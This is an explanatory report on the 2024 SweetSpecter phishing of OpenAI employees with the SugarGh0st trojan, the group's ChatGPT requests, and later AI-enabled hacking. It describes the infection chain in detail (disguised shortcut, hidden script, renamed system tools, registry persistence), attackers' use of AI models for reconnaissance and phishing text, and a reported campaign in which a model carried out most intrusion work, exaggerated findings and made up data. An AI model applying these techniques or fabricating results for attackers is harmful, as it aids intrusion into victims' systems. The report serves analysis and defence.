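# SweetSpecter: the 2024 phishing of OpenAI staff and the group's use of ChatGPT

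## What happened and how it became public

SweetSpecter is a suspected China-based hacking group that, in May 2024, tried to plant spying software on the computers of a few employees of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The attackers e-mailed the employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help, and attached an archive containing a remote access trojan called SugarGh0st. The attempt failed because OpenAI's security systems stopped the e-mails, according to the company's *SweetSpecter* (2024). OpenAI also banned a set of ChatGPT accounts that shared infrastructure with the attackers. Almost everything known about the attack comes from OpenAI and three firms that sell security products: Proofpoint, Cisco (through its research group Talos) and Palo Alto Networks (through its research group Unit 42).

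### Terms and names

Spear phishing targets a few chosen people with a message written to fit them, whereas ordinary phishing sends one deceptive message to many people in the hope that some will open a file or type in a password. A complaint about ChatGPT errors would suit OpenAI staff but hardly anyone else.

SugarGh0st is a remote access trojan (RAT), malware that lets an outsider operate the infected computer. The attackers can use it to record keystrokes, take screenshots, switch on the camera and copy files. They send it orders through a command-and-control server, a machine they run that the malware contacts over the internet. Investigators can use the server's address to link attacks, because two attacks that use the same address probably have the same people behind them.

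Analysts seldom know at first who is behind an intrusion, so they group intrusions by shared tools, servers or targets into "activity clusters", which they name long before they can identify a culprit. In its *Security Brief* of May 2024, Proofpoint called the cluster behind the OpenAI e-mails UNK_SweetSpecter. The UNK_ prefix marks a provisional name for a cluster that is still developing and that Proofpoint has not observed enough to give a number in its regular "TA" series. OpenAI dropped the prefix and wrote of SweetSpecter as an adversary.

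Each company names clusters of activity from its own data, so one set of attackers can have several names. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) concerns ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with a group that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity call UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388, respectively. Talos uses the name SneakyChef in connection with SugarGh0st, but the extent to which the various names cover the same people is disputed.

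### SugarGh0st before the OpenAI e-mails

The malware descends from Gh0st RAT, a tool developed by a Chinese group called the C. Rufus Security Team. Gh0st RAT's source code has been public since 2008, so anyone can adapt it. The Record's *Suspected China-based hackers target Uzbekistan gov't and South Koreans, Cisco says* reports that a range of hacking groups have used it for more than a decade against diplomatic, political, economic and military targets. A Gh0st variant on a victim's machine is therefore weak evidence of who put it there, though Cisco Talos counts the family among the favourite tools of Chinese-speaking attackers.

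Talos discovered and named SugarGh0st. Its researchers judged with high confidence that the malware was a new, customised Gh0st RAT, based on its command structure and strings in its code. The sample they analysed had a compilation date of 23 August 2023, and they thought the campaign had probably begun that month. Talos dates its report 30 November 2023.

That first report was based on four samples, each with a decoy, a harmless file that the victim sees while the malware installs itself. One sample had gone to users in Uzbekistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, with a decoy about a presidential decree on technical regulation. The other three had decoys in Korean: a forged Microsoft account notice, a copied news article about a cryptocurrency, and a guide to computer maintenance. Talos also saw requests to the attackers' control domains from South Korean internet addresses, which was further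 evidence of targets in South Korea.

The next target was a government agency in Kazakhstan. In late December 2023 the country's State Technical Service (STS) detected a wave of e-mails to the agency. The sender had created a Yahoo address resembling that of an employee in the agency's press service, and the decoy contained New Year's greetings. According to STS's *SugarGh0st RAT attacks Kazakhstan* (2024), the malware connected to a control domain that Talos had published a month earlier. The operators had evidently kept using the domain after it was exposed.

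Proofpoint saw "only a handful of campaigns" using SugarGh0st after November 2023. The targets included a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government organisation, but Proofpoint did not name them or date the attacks. Almost all the recipients' email addresses appeared to be publicly available. Proofpoint described these campaigns as extremely targeted, whereas STS had called the Kazakh campaign a mass mailing, so the operators' habits may have varied more than either account alone suggests.

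The longest list of targets dates from June 2024, a month after the OpenAI e-mails. Cisco Talos then named as potential targets:

- in Angola, the ministries of foreign affairs, of fisheries and marine resources, and of agriculture and forestry
- the foreign ministries of Turkmenistan, Kazakhstan, India and Latvia
- the Saudi embassy in Abu Dhabi

Talos had low confidence in this list because it had inferred the targets from the contents of the decoys. A circular from the Angolan fisheries ministry, for example, could be meant for an Angolan official or for a foreign diplomat who deals with Angola. Most of the decoys were scans of government papers that did not appear to be available on the internet, though a few had nothing to do with government, such as a registration form for a research conference. Talos did not say where the government papers came from, but the operators may have stolen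 them in earlier attacks.

Later reports dropped this caution. CyberScoop opened its story by describing a group that "has targeted" the foreign ministries and embassies of at least nine countries, and CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, listed Latvia as a target.

### From the first files to OpenAI's report

Preparations for the May campaign had begun by March 2024. Talos found that the campaign's control domain, account.gommask[.]online, was created that month, and saw computers looking up the domain until 21 April. Proofpoint lists 8 May as the date it first observed the malicious archive, "some problems.zip", and most of the files inside it.

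Later that month, perhaps within days, a "credible source" told OpenAI that the source's security team had seen SweetSpecter sending e-mails with malicious attachments to OpenAI employees, at both their work and personal addresses. OpenAI did not say which day it received the tip, so it is unclear whether the company learned of the campaign before the public did. It also did not identify the source, as The Washington Times (2024) pointed out. Proofpoint is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI credits it with the picture of the e-mail, but the description fits Yahoo just as well. Yahoo's security team, the Paranoids, was Proofpoint's partner in its investigation.

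Proofpoint published its findings on 16 May, according to Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024). It wrote that the campaign appeared to target fewer than ten people, all apparently connected directly to "a single leading US-based artificial intelligence organization", but it did not name OpenAI. Proofpoint had identified the connection from publicly available information about the recipients.

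The same post began by describing a broader campaign against American organisations involved in AI, "including those in academia, private industry, and government service". Proofpoint did not explain how several kinds of organisation fit with a single one, and later accounts differed. Dark Reading described the targets as AI experts in companies, government agencies and academia. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), published on 17 May, described them as people tied to one US artificial intelligence company, which Proofpoint had declined to name. The Axios story also mentions OpenAI, as a company that had just advertised for an insider risk investigator. Talos's June report combined the two versions, describing one American organisation working on AI "across academia, the private technology sector, and government services".

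The name became public on 9 October 2024, when OpenAI announced a new threat report in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). The report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), dealt mostly with propaganda networks and gave the SweetSpecter case a few pages. OpenAI also has the case study on a separate web page, dated 1 October. OpenAI and Proofpoint were almost certainly describing the same campaign, since their accounts give the same month, malware and archive name, and OpenAI's picture of the e-mail comes from Proofpoint.

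OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the attackers had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the phishing messages out of their corporate e-mail. OpenAI's account is less firm about the employees' personal accounts, which a company's mail filters would not normally protect. It said only in general terms that the phishing was unsuccessful and that its security mechanisms had blocked the e-mails before they reached inboxes, and it did not say how it had checked. Neither OpenAI nor Proofpoint reported an infected machine.

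Proofpoint analysed the e-mail and the files and traced the control server. Yahoo's security team, the Paranoids, collaborated with Proofpoint, and with Talos on its June report. Proofpoint and Talos thanked the team but didn't say what it had contributed. OpenAI identified itself as the target, checked with its employees, and looked into the attackers' wider infrastructure, which led it to the ChatGPT accounts.

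### Was it the first such disclosure?

OpenAI understood this to be the first time SweetSpecter had been publicly identified as targeting an American AI company. It described the group's earlier reported activity as focused on political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

The campaign became public in May 2024, almost five months before OpenAI's own report. Proofpoint announced in the title of a post that someone was using the SugarGh0st malware against American AI experts, and it linked all of the targets to one leading organization. Axios described that organization as a company the next day. In October, OpenAI identified itself as the target.

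The sentence can also be read more generously, with "this" meaning the whole May campaign, including Proofpoint's disclosure. OpenAI's PDF links to Proofpoint, Talos and Unit 42 alongside the passage, so OpenAI was not hiding Proofpoint's report. On this reading, the claim about AI companies agrees with the earlier reports on SugarGh0st, none of which mentions an AI company. The description of earlier victims still does not fit, because the Proofpoint post that OpenAI linked to also mentions a US telecommunications company and an international media organisation.

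Either way, the claim is about one group's publicly known targets. The Washington Times reported it as the first time SweetSpecter "was spotted" targeting an AI company in the US, which changes a claim about what had been made public into one about what had been detected.

### Press coverage and the Chinese response

The October report appeared less than a month before the US presidential election, and much of the press read it as a report on elections. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI* led with more than 20 attempts to influence elections worldwide, but OpenAI had counted more than 20 operations of all kinds and only four networks with any election content. Firstpost's *OpenAI claims to have foiled China-backed election interference, phishing attacks* (2024) combined election interference with phishing in its headline. By OpenAI's account, none of those four networks was Chinese. One was Iranian,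 one came from Rwanda, one belonged to an Israeli company, and one concentrated on Azerbaijan and its neighbours.

Bloomberg led with the phishing. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, used OpenAI's wording, a "suspected China-based group", and mentioned the episode alongside the prosecution of a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees* reported that OpenAI said the hackers were "connected to the Chinese government", but OpenAI had not written this about SweetSpecter. A group based in China does not necessarily work for the state, and Proofpoint had said in May that it could not tie the campaigns to a specific state objective with high confidence.

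Chinese officials do not seem to have responded directly to the disclosure. Fiegerman reported only that Beijing has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking. The Chinese foreign ministry's transcript from the day after the report, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 10, 2024*, contains no question or remark about OpenAI, and neither does the ministry's transcript for October 11.

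Hacking came up at the ministry's regular press conference on October 14, 2024, in connection with Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to the Chinese state. Mao accused some American technology firms of spreading a false narrative about Chinese hacking for their own gain, and the US of planting Chinese-language strings in attacks so that investigators would blame China. Mao did not mention SweetSpecter or SugarGh0st, but the second accusation is relevant to both. Talos's case for Chinese-speaking operators relies partly on Chinese names in the properties of two decoy files, and a forger could easily add such names.

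Chinese officials have been more willing to comment on OpenAI's later reports. In June 2025, after OpenAI described further China-linked misuse of its models, China's foreign ministry said there was "no basis" for the company's claims (Claims Journal, 2025). When asked about a 2026 report on Chinese propaganda, the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but firmly opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*.

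## How the e-mail was meant to infect a computer

As far as Proofpoint's published analysis shows, the attack exploited no flaw in Windows or in any mail program. For it to work, the recipient had to open the attached archive and then a file inside it, so the attackers relied more on a believable story than on sophisticated code.

### The recipients and the story

Proofpoint called the fewer than ten recipients AI experts, but neither it nor OpenAI described their jobs. It is also unclear how the attackers found their addresses. Proofpoint said that almost all the recipients' addresses seemed to be public, but it was describing every SugarGh0st campaign it had seen since November 2023. This may not be true of the OpenAI employees' personal addresses, which are usually harder to find or guess than work addresses.

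The messages came from a free e-mail account, which was no disadvantage because many ordinary ChatGPT users would write from one. In the earlier attack on Kazakhstan, the sender had needed an address that resembled a real press officer's.

Only a redacted picture of the e-mail is public, but several people have paraphrased it. According to Dark Reading, the sender claimed to have had problems with an AI tool and asked the recipient either to answer some questions or to forward them to the relevant technical staff. The questions were supposedly in the attachment. OpenAI identified the tool as ChatGPT, and Axios adds that the sender claimed to use it for work.

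This story suits the staff of an AI company. ChatGPT has so many users that a complaint from a stranger is unremarkable, and people who report a fault often attach a description or screenshots, which gives the recipient a reason to open a file. The request to forward the questions could also have spread the malware within the company, since a technical employee would probably trust an attachment more if it came from a colleague. However, customers don't normally send support requests to an employee's private address, which makes the story less convincing.

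SweetSpecter posed as a customer of OpenAI to reach its staff, whereas criminals who use the names of AI products more often pose as the company to reach its customers. For example, Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a ChatGPT-themed phishing attack from May 2026 that led people to web pages collecting their credit card details, names and addresses.

### The archive and the shortcut

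The e-mail had a zip archive attached, called "some problems.zip". Opening a zip archive does not in itself run anything. The archive contained a Windows shortcut, "some problems.lnk".

A shortcut is a small file that normally points to a program or document stored elsewhere on the computer. It can also pass instructions to the program it opens, and attackers use this to run their own code. According to Unit 42, the trick works on people because Windows never displays the ".lnk" ending on the desktop or in its file browser, and whoever makes the shortcut can choose its icon. Usually the only visible sign of a shortcut is a small arrow in the corner of the icon. The employee would therefore have seen an item called "some problems", perhaps with the icon of a document. Cisco Talos found that the equivalent shortcut in 2023 imitated the decoy document. Proofpoint called the 2024 shortcut nearly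 identical to the earlier ones but did not describe its icon.

If the employee had double-clicked the shortcut, Windows would have followed its hidden instructions to extract a short JavaScript program from the same file, save it in a temporary folder and run it. Because the program did not have to be downloaded, a filter on web traffic would not have caught it at this point.

There was nothing exotic about the method. Unit 42 counted 21,098 malicious shortcut files in 2023 and 68,392 in 2024.

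The mail system was the best place to stop the attack, because hardly anyone has a good reason to e-mail a shortcut, and a filter can look for one inside an archive. Organisations can also protect the computer itself by turning on Windows rules described in Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference*, one of which blocks programs, scripts and archives that arrive through e-mail or webmail. A wary employee could also have right-clicked the shortcut and checked its properties, where an unusually long or strange target is a warning sign.

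The attackers had made the shortcut easier to detect by reusing old work. Proofpoint found that it contained many of the same hidden details as the files Talos had made public, including the same false timestamps. Talos had released detection signatures for those files in November 2023, and a scanner using them may well have recognised the new shortcut.

### The document on the screen and the script behind it

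The script contained three further files, stored as encoded text: a Word document, a scripting tool and an encrypted copy of SugarGh0st.

The employee would have seen only the document, which listed what looked like error and service messages from ChatGPT. This matched the story in the e-mail, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect that anything else had happened.

Proofpoint did not publish every step that the 2024 script took in the background, but it found that the attack used the second of two methods that Talos had described in 2023. In that method, the script copied the program that Windows uses to run scripts, gave the copy the name of another Windows component, and used it to run itself again. Anyone checking the list of running programs would have seen a familiar name.

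The script also ensured that the infection would survive a restart. The Windows registry, a database of settings, includes a list of programs to start whenever the user signs in. The script added an entry to this list that would run the script again and reload SugarGh0st. In 2023 the entry was called "CTFMON.exe", after a genuine part of Windows. In 2024 it was "CTFM0N.exe", with a zero in place of the letter O, which would have defeated a search for the exact old name.

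A defender had several chances to stop this script. Microsoft lists one rule that blocks scripts that appear to hide their purpose and another that blocks the use of copied or impersonated system tools, and this script did both. A third rule, which stops scripts from launching downloaded programs, might have helped less because the script carried its own copy of the malware. These are Microsoft's current rules, which may differ from those available in May 2024, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used any of them.

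### Running SugarGh0st in memory

A script like this one cannot normally call the low-level Windows functions needed to load code into memory. The attackers got around this limit with DynamicWrapperX, a legitimate tool by the developer Yuri Popov that gives scripts access to those functions. They named the file "libeay32.dll" to disguise it as a component of the encryption library OpenSSL.

The script would have used this tool to run a small piece of machine code, which would have decrypted and decompressed SugarGh0st and started it directly in memory. In the 2023 attack, it ran inside the renamed copy of the Windows script program. During this stage, the employee would have seen only the document that was already open.

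The arrangement keeps only an encrypted copy of SugarGh0st on the disk, so antivirus software that compares files with known malware may miss it. Software that monitors what programs do, or that examines memory, has a better chance of detecting it.

A defender could also look for DynamicWrapperX, for which Talos had issued a detection signature. But Proofpoint warned that the file had turned up in other attacks, and Proofpoint's records of it go back to February 2022. Finding it on a computer would be a good reason to investigate, but would not show that SugarGh0st was there.

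### What SugarGh0st can do

The fullest description of the malware comes from Talos, which analyzed a sample from August 2023. When it started, the sample began recording keystrokes and saving them in a folder named after WinRAR, a common program for opening archives. It also tried to contact its control server every ten seconds. Once connected, it sent a fixed sequence of bytes to identify itself, then a description of the computer, including its name, Windows version and drives.

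The description also covered a registry entry under the name of ODBC, a standard way for programs to connect to databases. Dark Reading thought that the malware looked for such entries to help the attackers steal data and move to other machines. But one of the commands Talos listed creates that entry, so the operators may simply have used it to mark computers.

Talos listed 40 commands in all. With them, an operator could:

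- search, copy, move and delete files, and transfer them in either direction
- take screenshots, and control the mouse and keyboard
- type commands as if sitting at the machine
- stop programs and background services, or shut the computer down
- erase the Windows event logs, which investigators use to work out what happened

Talos also found that the malware could capture images from the camera. File transfer and keylogging were probably the most serious of these functions for an AI company, because an attacker could use them to steal documents and passwords from an employee with access to internal systems.

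The 2024 sample was a slightly reduced version. Proofpoint found the same keylogging, opening signal to the server and methods of sending out data, but fewer commands, and did not specify which were missing. OpenAI's account mentions running commands, taking screenshots and stealing data, so the sample presumably still had those functions. Whether it could still use the camera or erase logs is unknown.

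The malware also connected to a new server, account.gommask[.]online. That address resembled no well-known service, whereas earlier versions had used addresses that imitated Google Drive. The sample's internal version number was 2024.2, which Proofpoint did not explain. It could mean February 2024, since the 2023 samples had a code made up of a month and a year, or the second version of 2024.

Even at this stage, a defender could have detected the infection from its network traffic, because few ordinary programs contact an unfamiliar server every ten seconds and start with the same bytes each time. Proofpoint released network signatures for the opening signal and for connections to the new address, which could help other organisations after mid-May but came too late for anyone infected on the first day.

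### Simple tools and a short list of targets

Proofpoint judged that the SugarGh0st campaigns did not use "technically sophisticated malware or attack chains", and the details support this. The attackers adapted an old trojan whose code was public, used someone else's scripting tool, and reused a method that Talos had publicly explained about five months earlier. OpenAI, however, wrote about the need to stay ahead of "sophisticated adversaries" when discussing the case. That phrase may refer to attackers in general, and nothing published about this e-mail supports that description.

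Axios said phishing campaigns are rarely so precise and limited. Sending fewer than ten e-mails helps an attacker avoid detection, because security firms learn about new attacks largely from the copies that reach their customers. Proofpoint concluded that even the operators of very narrowly targeted campaigns may rely on common tools to get in.

Simple tools can be a sensible choice for attackers, who lose little if the attack fails and can save their better methods for later if it works. But the shortcut and the malware were both made for Windows, so opening the attachment on a Mac or a phone would not have infected the device.

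### What stopped the e-mails

OpenAI said its security mechanisms had blocked the messages before they reached "employee inboxes", but it was specific only about corporate e-mail. The phrase could include the personal accounts, though it probably doesn't, since the company's filters would not have covered them. Fiegerman quoted the sentence about corporate e-mail and did not mention the personal accounts.

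OpenAI included both kinds of account when it called the phishing unsuccessful. For the personal accounts, this could mean that the mail provider rejected the messages, that they landed in a spam folder, or that employees read them but did not open the attachment. It could even mean that someone opened the file but happened to be using a device that the malware could not infect.

The provider may well have rejected the e-mail. Google's *File types blocked in Gmail* lists shortcuts and scripts among the attachments that Gmail blocks, even inside a zip archive, and Google had the same rule on 13 May 2024, five days after Proofpoint first saw the archive. If the employees used Gmail, it would probably have blocked the attachment. The attackers also probably didn't send the archive from a Gmail account, because of the same rule. But OpenAI did not name the employees' mail providers, and other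 services may have been less strict.

Attackers have good reason to try personal accounts. Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, said a Russian group liked such accounts because they could hold sensitive information "but often with a lower security bar". An attacker can also get around the company's mail filter if an employee reads personal mail on a work computer. OpenAI did not say whether any recipients did this, or whether its security team examined their personal devices.

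There is one small piece of outside evidence that nobody was infected. A computer running this version of SugarGh0st would have had to look up the address of the new control server. In June 2024, Talos reported lookups only until 21 April, before the e-mails that Proofpoint analysed. Talos did not identify the computers behind those earlier lookups. Its records come from Cisco's Umbrella service, which covers only part of the world's internet traffic, so an infected home computer could easily be missing from them.

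## What the operators asked ChatGPT

### How OpenAI found the accounts

OpenAI found the ChatGPT accounts by examining the infrastructure behind the phishing, which they shared. Based on this link and an assessment from a "credible source", it concluded that the accounts probably belonged to SweetSpecter and banned them.

OpenAI did not say what kind of infrastructure the accounts and the phishing shared, and the strength of the link depends on this. If someone logged in to ChatGPT from a server that also controlled SugarGh0st, that person very probably worked with the attackers, because few other people would have had access to it. The link would be much weaker if they shared only a commercial VPN, because many unrelated customers can appear to come from the same address. This is a realistic possibility for users in China, where OpenAI does not allow access to its models. The operators of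 two Chinese propaganda campaigns used VPNs to get around that restriction, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

Even a private server would not identify who used ChatGPT. The users may have been the people who sent the e-mails, or they could have been colleagues, contractors or another group with access to the same machines.

OpenAI had firmer evidence in a later case. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts, at least one of which had an e-mail address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Strangers are much less likely to share an e-mail account than a network address. OpenAI reported no such match for SweetSpecter.

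### The twelve published requests

OpenAI published twelve examples of what the operators asked, each paraphrased in one line. It did not say how it chose them or how many other requests there were.

Five are about reconnaissance, the gathering of information before an attack. The operators asked about:

- vulnerabilities in various applications
- specific CVE numbers, which identify publicly known flaws
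- content management systems, the software behind many websites, that are popular abroad
- how people build scanners that cover the whole internet
- how to find versions of Log4j that are open to a flaw called Log4Shell

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. The flaw lets an outsider run code on the machine. It became public in December 2021 and a fix soon followed, so the operators were presumably looking for systems whose owners had never installed the fix.

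OpenAI classed two requests as vulnerability research. In one, an operator asked about using a common website-testing tool to plant a backdoor on a server. In the other, an operator asked for help finding ways to exploit the infrastructure of "a prominent car manufacturer". The second request is the only example that concerns a particular company, and neither Proofpoint nor Talos had listed a carmaker among SugarGh0st's targets. OpenAI did not name the manufacturer or say whether an attack followed.

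Three requests were for help with code. Two, one filed under scripting and the other under development, were about programs that send text messages automatically. Such programs could send phishing messages, but businesses use similar code for appointment reminders. The third, also filed under scripting, was for help debugging an extension to a cybersecurity tool that OpenAI did not name.

The last two examples are the closest to phishing. In one, an operator asked which themes would interest government department employees and what to name attachments so that filters would not block them. In the other, someone supplied a job recruitment message and asked for variations. The interest in government staff fits the decoys Talos had collected, which were mostly government papers, but many other hacking groups also target governments.

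Few of these requests would look suspicious on their own. A system administrator might well ask about Log4Shell in order to fix it. In 2025 OpenAI described such requests as a "gray zone" and said it looked for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single messages. It did not say whether its monitoring had flagged any of SweetSpecter's accounts before the tip.

### Microsoft's categories and MITRE's catalogues

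OpenAI took its category names from Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, a February 2024 post prepared with OpenAI. The post described how five state-linked groups from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China were using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Its appendix defined nine categories of misuse, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", so that companies could describe what they saw in the same terms.

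The SweetSpecter examples fall into five of the nine. The other four cover:

- preparing the harmful part of an attack
- hiding from detection systems
- getting past security features such as two-factor authentication
- developing tools and plans

The categories overlap, since Microsoft's definitions of reconnaissance and vulnerability research both mention finding vulnerabilities. Microsoft classed a North Korean group's questions about a publicly known flaw as vulnerability research, but OpenAI classed SweetSpecter's questions about CVE numbers as reconnaissance. The number of examples in each category is therefore a poor guide to what the operators mostly did.

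OpenAI itself also used the categories inconsistently. The summary at the start of the case in its October 2024 report lists "anomaly detection evasion" among SweetSpecter's activities, but none of the twelve examples has that label. OpenAI may have been referring to the question about attachment names, which comes closest to evasion, or to requests it did not publish. The summary also leaves out social engineering, which has two examples. The summary on the separate web page mentions support for spear phishing instead of evasion.

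Microsoft said it was working to add the categories to ATT&CK or ATLAS, two public catalogues run by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK describes techniques that attackers have used in practice, and ATLAS covers threats involving AI systems. The categories were still only Microsoft's proposal when OpenAI used them, but OpenAI headed its column of labels "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which could give the impression that MITRE had already adopted them.

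MITRE has since covered the subject, but apparently did not adopt the nine categories as they stood. One ATT&CK entry, reproduced in Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence*, groups reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering and payloads under obtaining AI tools. ATLAS has a similarly broad entry, MITRE's *Generative AI*.

MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an ATT&CK entry from March 2026 on asking AI services about potential targets, is a closer match to Microsoft's reconnaissance category. Its examples involve APT42 and Kimsuky, not SweetSpecter. The next version of ATT&CK also included an entry called "Generate Content", according to the security firm SCYTHE. MITRE added more AI techniques in October 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026).

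### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it banned, when the operators used them or which models they used. On timing, it said only that they were using its models while "simultaneously" sending phishing e-mails to its employees and to governments, so it is unclear whether any of the requests helped to prepare the May campaign.

The published examples leave out ChatGPT's answers, which is an important omission. ChatGPT may have refused to help with the request about the car manufacturer, given general advice or provided something useful. OpenAI could have said more without revealing anything dangerous. Microsoft, for instance, had reported in February that a model refused to help a Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, with potentially malicious code.

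OpenAI also did not say whether ChatGPT had helped write the emails to its staff. None of the twelve examples mentions OpenAI or a customer's complaint, and the two social engineering requests concern government employees and a job offer. The attackers could easily have written a short request for support themselves or used another company's model.

OpenAI disclosed that its investigators had used ChatGPT to analyse, sort, translate and summarise the operators' conversations, which suggests that at least some were not in English. It expected future models to be able to analyse malicious attachments too. It did not report how often ChatGPT had made mistakes in this work, but said that its investigations in general still needed a great deal of human judgement.

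### Did ChatGPT give the operators anything new?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the abilities an AI model gives an attacker beyond those available from other sources. OpenAI concluded that its models did not appear to have given SweetSpecter "novel capabilities or directions" that the group could not have found in several public sources.

Most of the published requests support this. Public databases describe flaws by CVE number, security firms had written about Log4Shell at length, and anyone can read the instructions for common testing tools. The attack on OpenAI's staff also fits the conclusion, since it used an old trojan and a method that Talos had already explained.

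The request about the car manufacturer is harder to judge. Attackers cannot normally look up a working way into a particular company's systems, so OpenAI's conclusion implies that ChatGPT did not provide one. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing ChatGPT's answer.

OpenAI also had an interest in the result. It sells access to the models, and evidence that they had made a hacking group more capable would have been embarrassing. Such evidence would also have fitted poorly with OpenAI's assessment that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, did not materially advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities. OpenAI described its findings about attackers as consistent with that assessment. In February, Microsoft had reached a similar view of attackers' use of AI, but this was not an independent check because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and had worked with it on the same cases.

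I think the bigger weakness is in the standard OpenAI used.

Almost everything in ordinary hacking is public somewhere, so a model could help attackers a great deal without giving them anything new. It could save hours of reading, fix a script that an operator could not fix alone, or write ten versions of a recruitment message in fluent English. In the same report, OpenAI said its models had offered an Iranian group only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond public tools, which allows for a small gain. It said this was similar to what it had found with SweetSpecter.

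OpenAI gave more weight to saved time when describing its own work. It said that AI tools had cut some steps of its investigations "from days to minutes", which it considered a powerful advantage for defenders. Attackers who use a model to debug code or rewrite messages may save time too, but OpenAI did not report a comparison of similar operators working with and without the model, which would be needed to measure how much.

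### How the answer has changed since 2024

In the published examples, SweetSpecter's operators asked ChatGPT questions and requested text or code, but they had to carry out any attack themselves.

In October 2025, OpenAI again reported no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, and added that the models had consistently refused openly malicious requests. It wrote that the Chinese-language operators with the matching e-mail address mainly wanted "incremental efficiency" in work they already did, such as writing phishing messages and debugging tools.

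The following month, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a very different use of AI. A group that Anthropic considered Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's AI model run commands as well as write them, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

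The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, so by OpenAI's 2024 standard it might have gained nothing novel. But it could attack many organisations at once with very little human work, which shows that saving enough time can amount to gaining a new ability. The operators had to check the model's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data. Anthropic, like OpenAI, was reporting on its own product, and its account could both damage its reputation and advertise the model's capabilities.

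Such attacks were still unusual in early 2026. In a survey that March, Microsoft found that most malicious use of AI was to produce text, code or media, while people still chose the targets and made the decisions. SweetSpecter's requests would fit that description. Microsoft had seen attackers experiment with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, but not yet on a large scale.

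There are signs of a shift, however. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over the year to March 2026. They rated 33% of users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the last six. The rating is Anthropic's own, and the researchers acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also noted that ATT&CK had no entries for attacks in which an AI agent links the stages by itself, so a table like OpenAI's would not show what set the most dangerous users apart.

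OpenAI's June 2026 report covers only the two propaganda campaigns, so it does not update the company's finding on hacking. OpenAI's assessment of its models has changed, though. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI made this judgement under its Preparedness Framework, which it had also cited in its 2024 assessment of GPT-4o.

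The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

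The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An ordinary ChatGPT user would face the safeguards, and a real company might notice the intrusion. Even so, OpenAI's 2024 finding no longer shows what its models can do. SweetSpecter's operators asked for help finding a way into a company's systems, whereas the Astra models broke into a simulated company and carried out the attack themselves.

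## Who was behind it and what they wanted

The published evidence that SweetSpecter's members speak Chinese is fair, but the evidence that they are based in China is thin, and the evidence that they work for the Chinese government is indirect. This evidence comes from other SugarGh0st attacks, because neither OpenAI nor Proofpoint reported any trace of Chinese in the files that the attackers sent to OpenAI's staff.

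### Language

The earliest evidence came from two of the 2023 decoy documents. Cisco Talos found that the name recorded as the last editor of each was in Simplified Chinese. One means roughly "sing lightly, croon", and the other seems to be the name of a Chinese novelist. Talos also cited the attackers' preference for a Gh0st RAT variant and their interest in Uzbekistan, which Chinese groups had targeted before. It concluded with low confidence that the operators spoke Chinese.

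That caution was reasonable because the names are easy to forge and could belong to someone who edited the files before the attackers obtained them.

In June 2024 Talos raised its confidence to medium, partly because the language in a self-extracting archive among its new samples supported the earlier judgement. Talos also cited the foreign ministries and other government bodies among the targets. This evidence adds little, because Talos had only low confidence in its list of targets and many countries spy on foreign ministries.

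Proofpoint, a second company that checked the evidence, confirmed the language traces in earlier campaigns it had observed itself. But it found no other kind of evidence, and wrote that it had no "additional intelligence to strengthen this attribution".

All of this applies to the OpenAI e-mails only if the same people sent them. An imitator could have copied the shortcut, since Talos's samples were public. Stronger evidence of a link is that one machine briefly hosted both the old and new control domains.

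### Location

OpenAI was the only company that studied the e-mails or SugarGh0st to describe the group as based in China, and it qualified this as "suspected". It published no evidence about where the operators were. It cited the unnamed "credible source" only to support its view that the ChatGPT accounts probably belonged to SweetSpecter.

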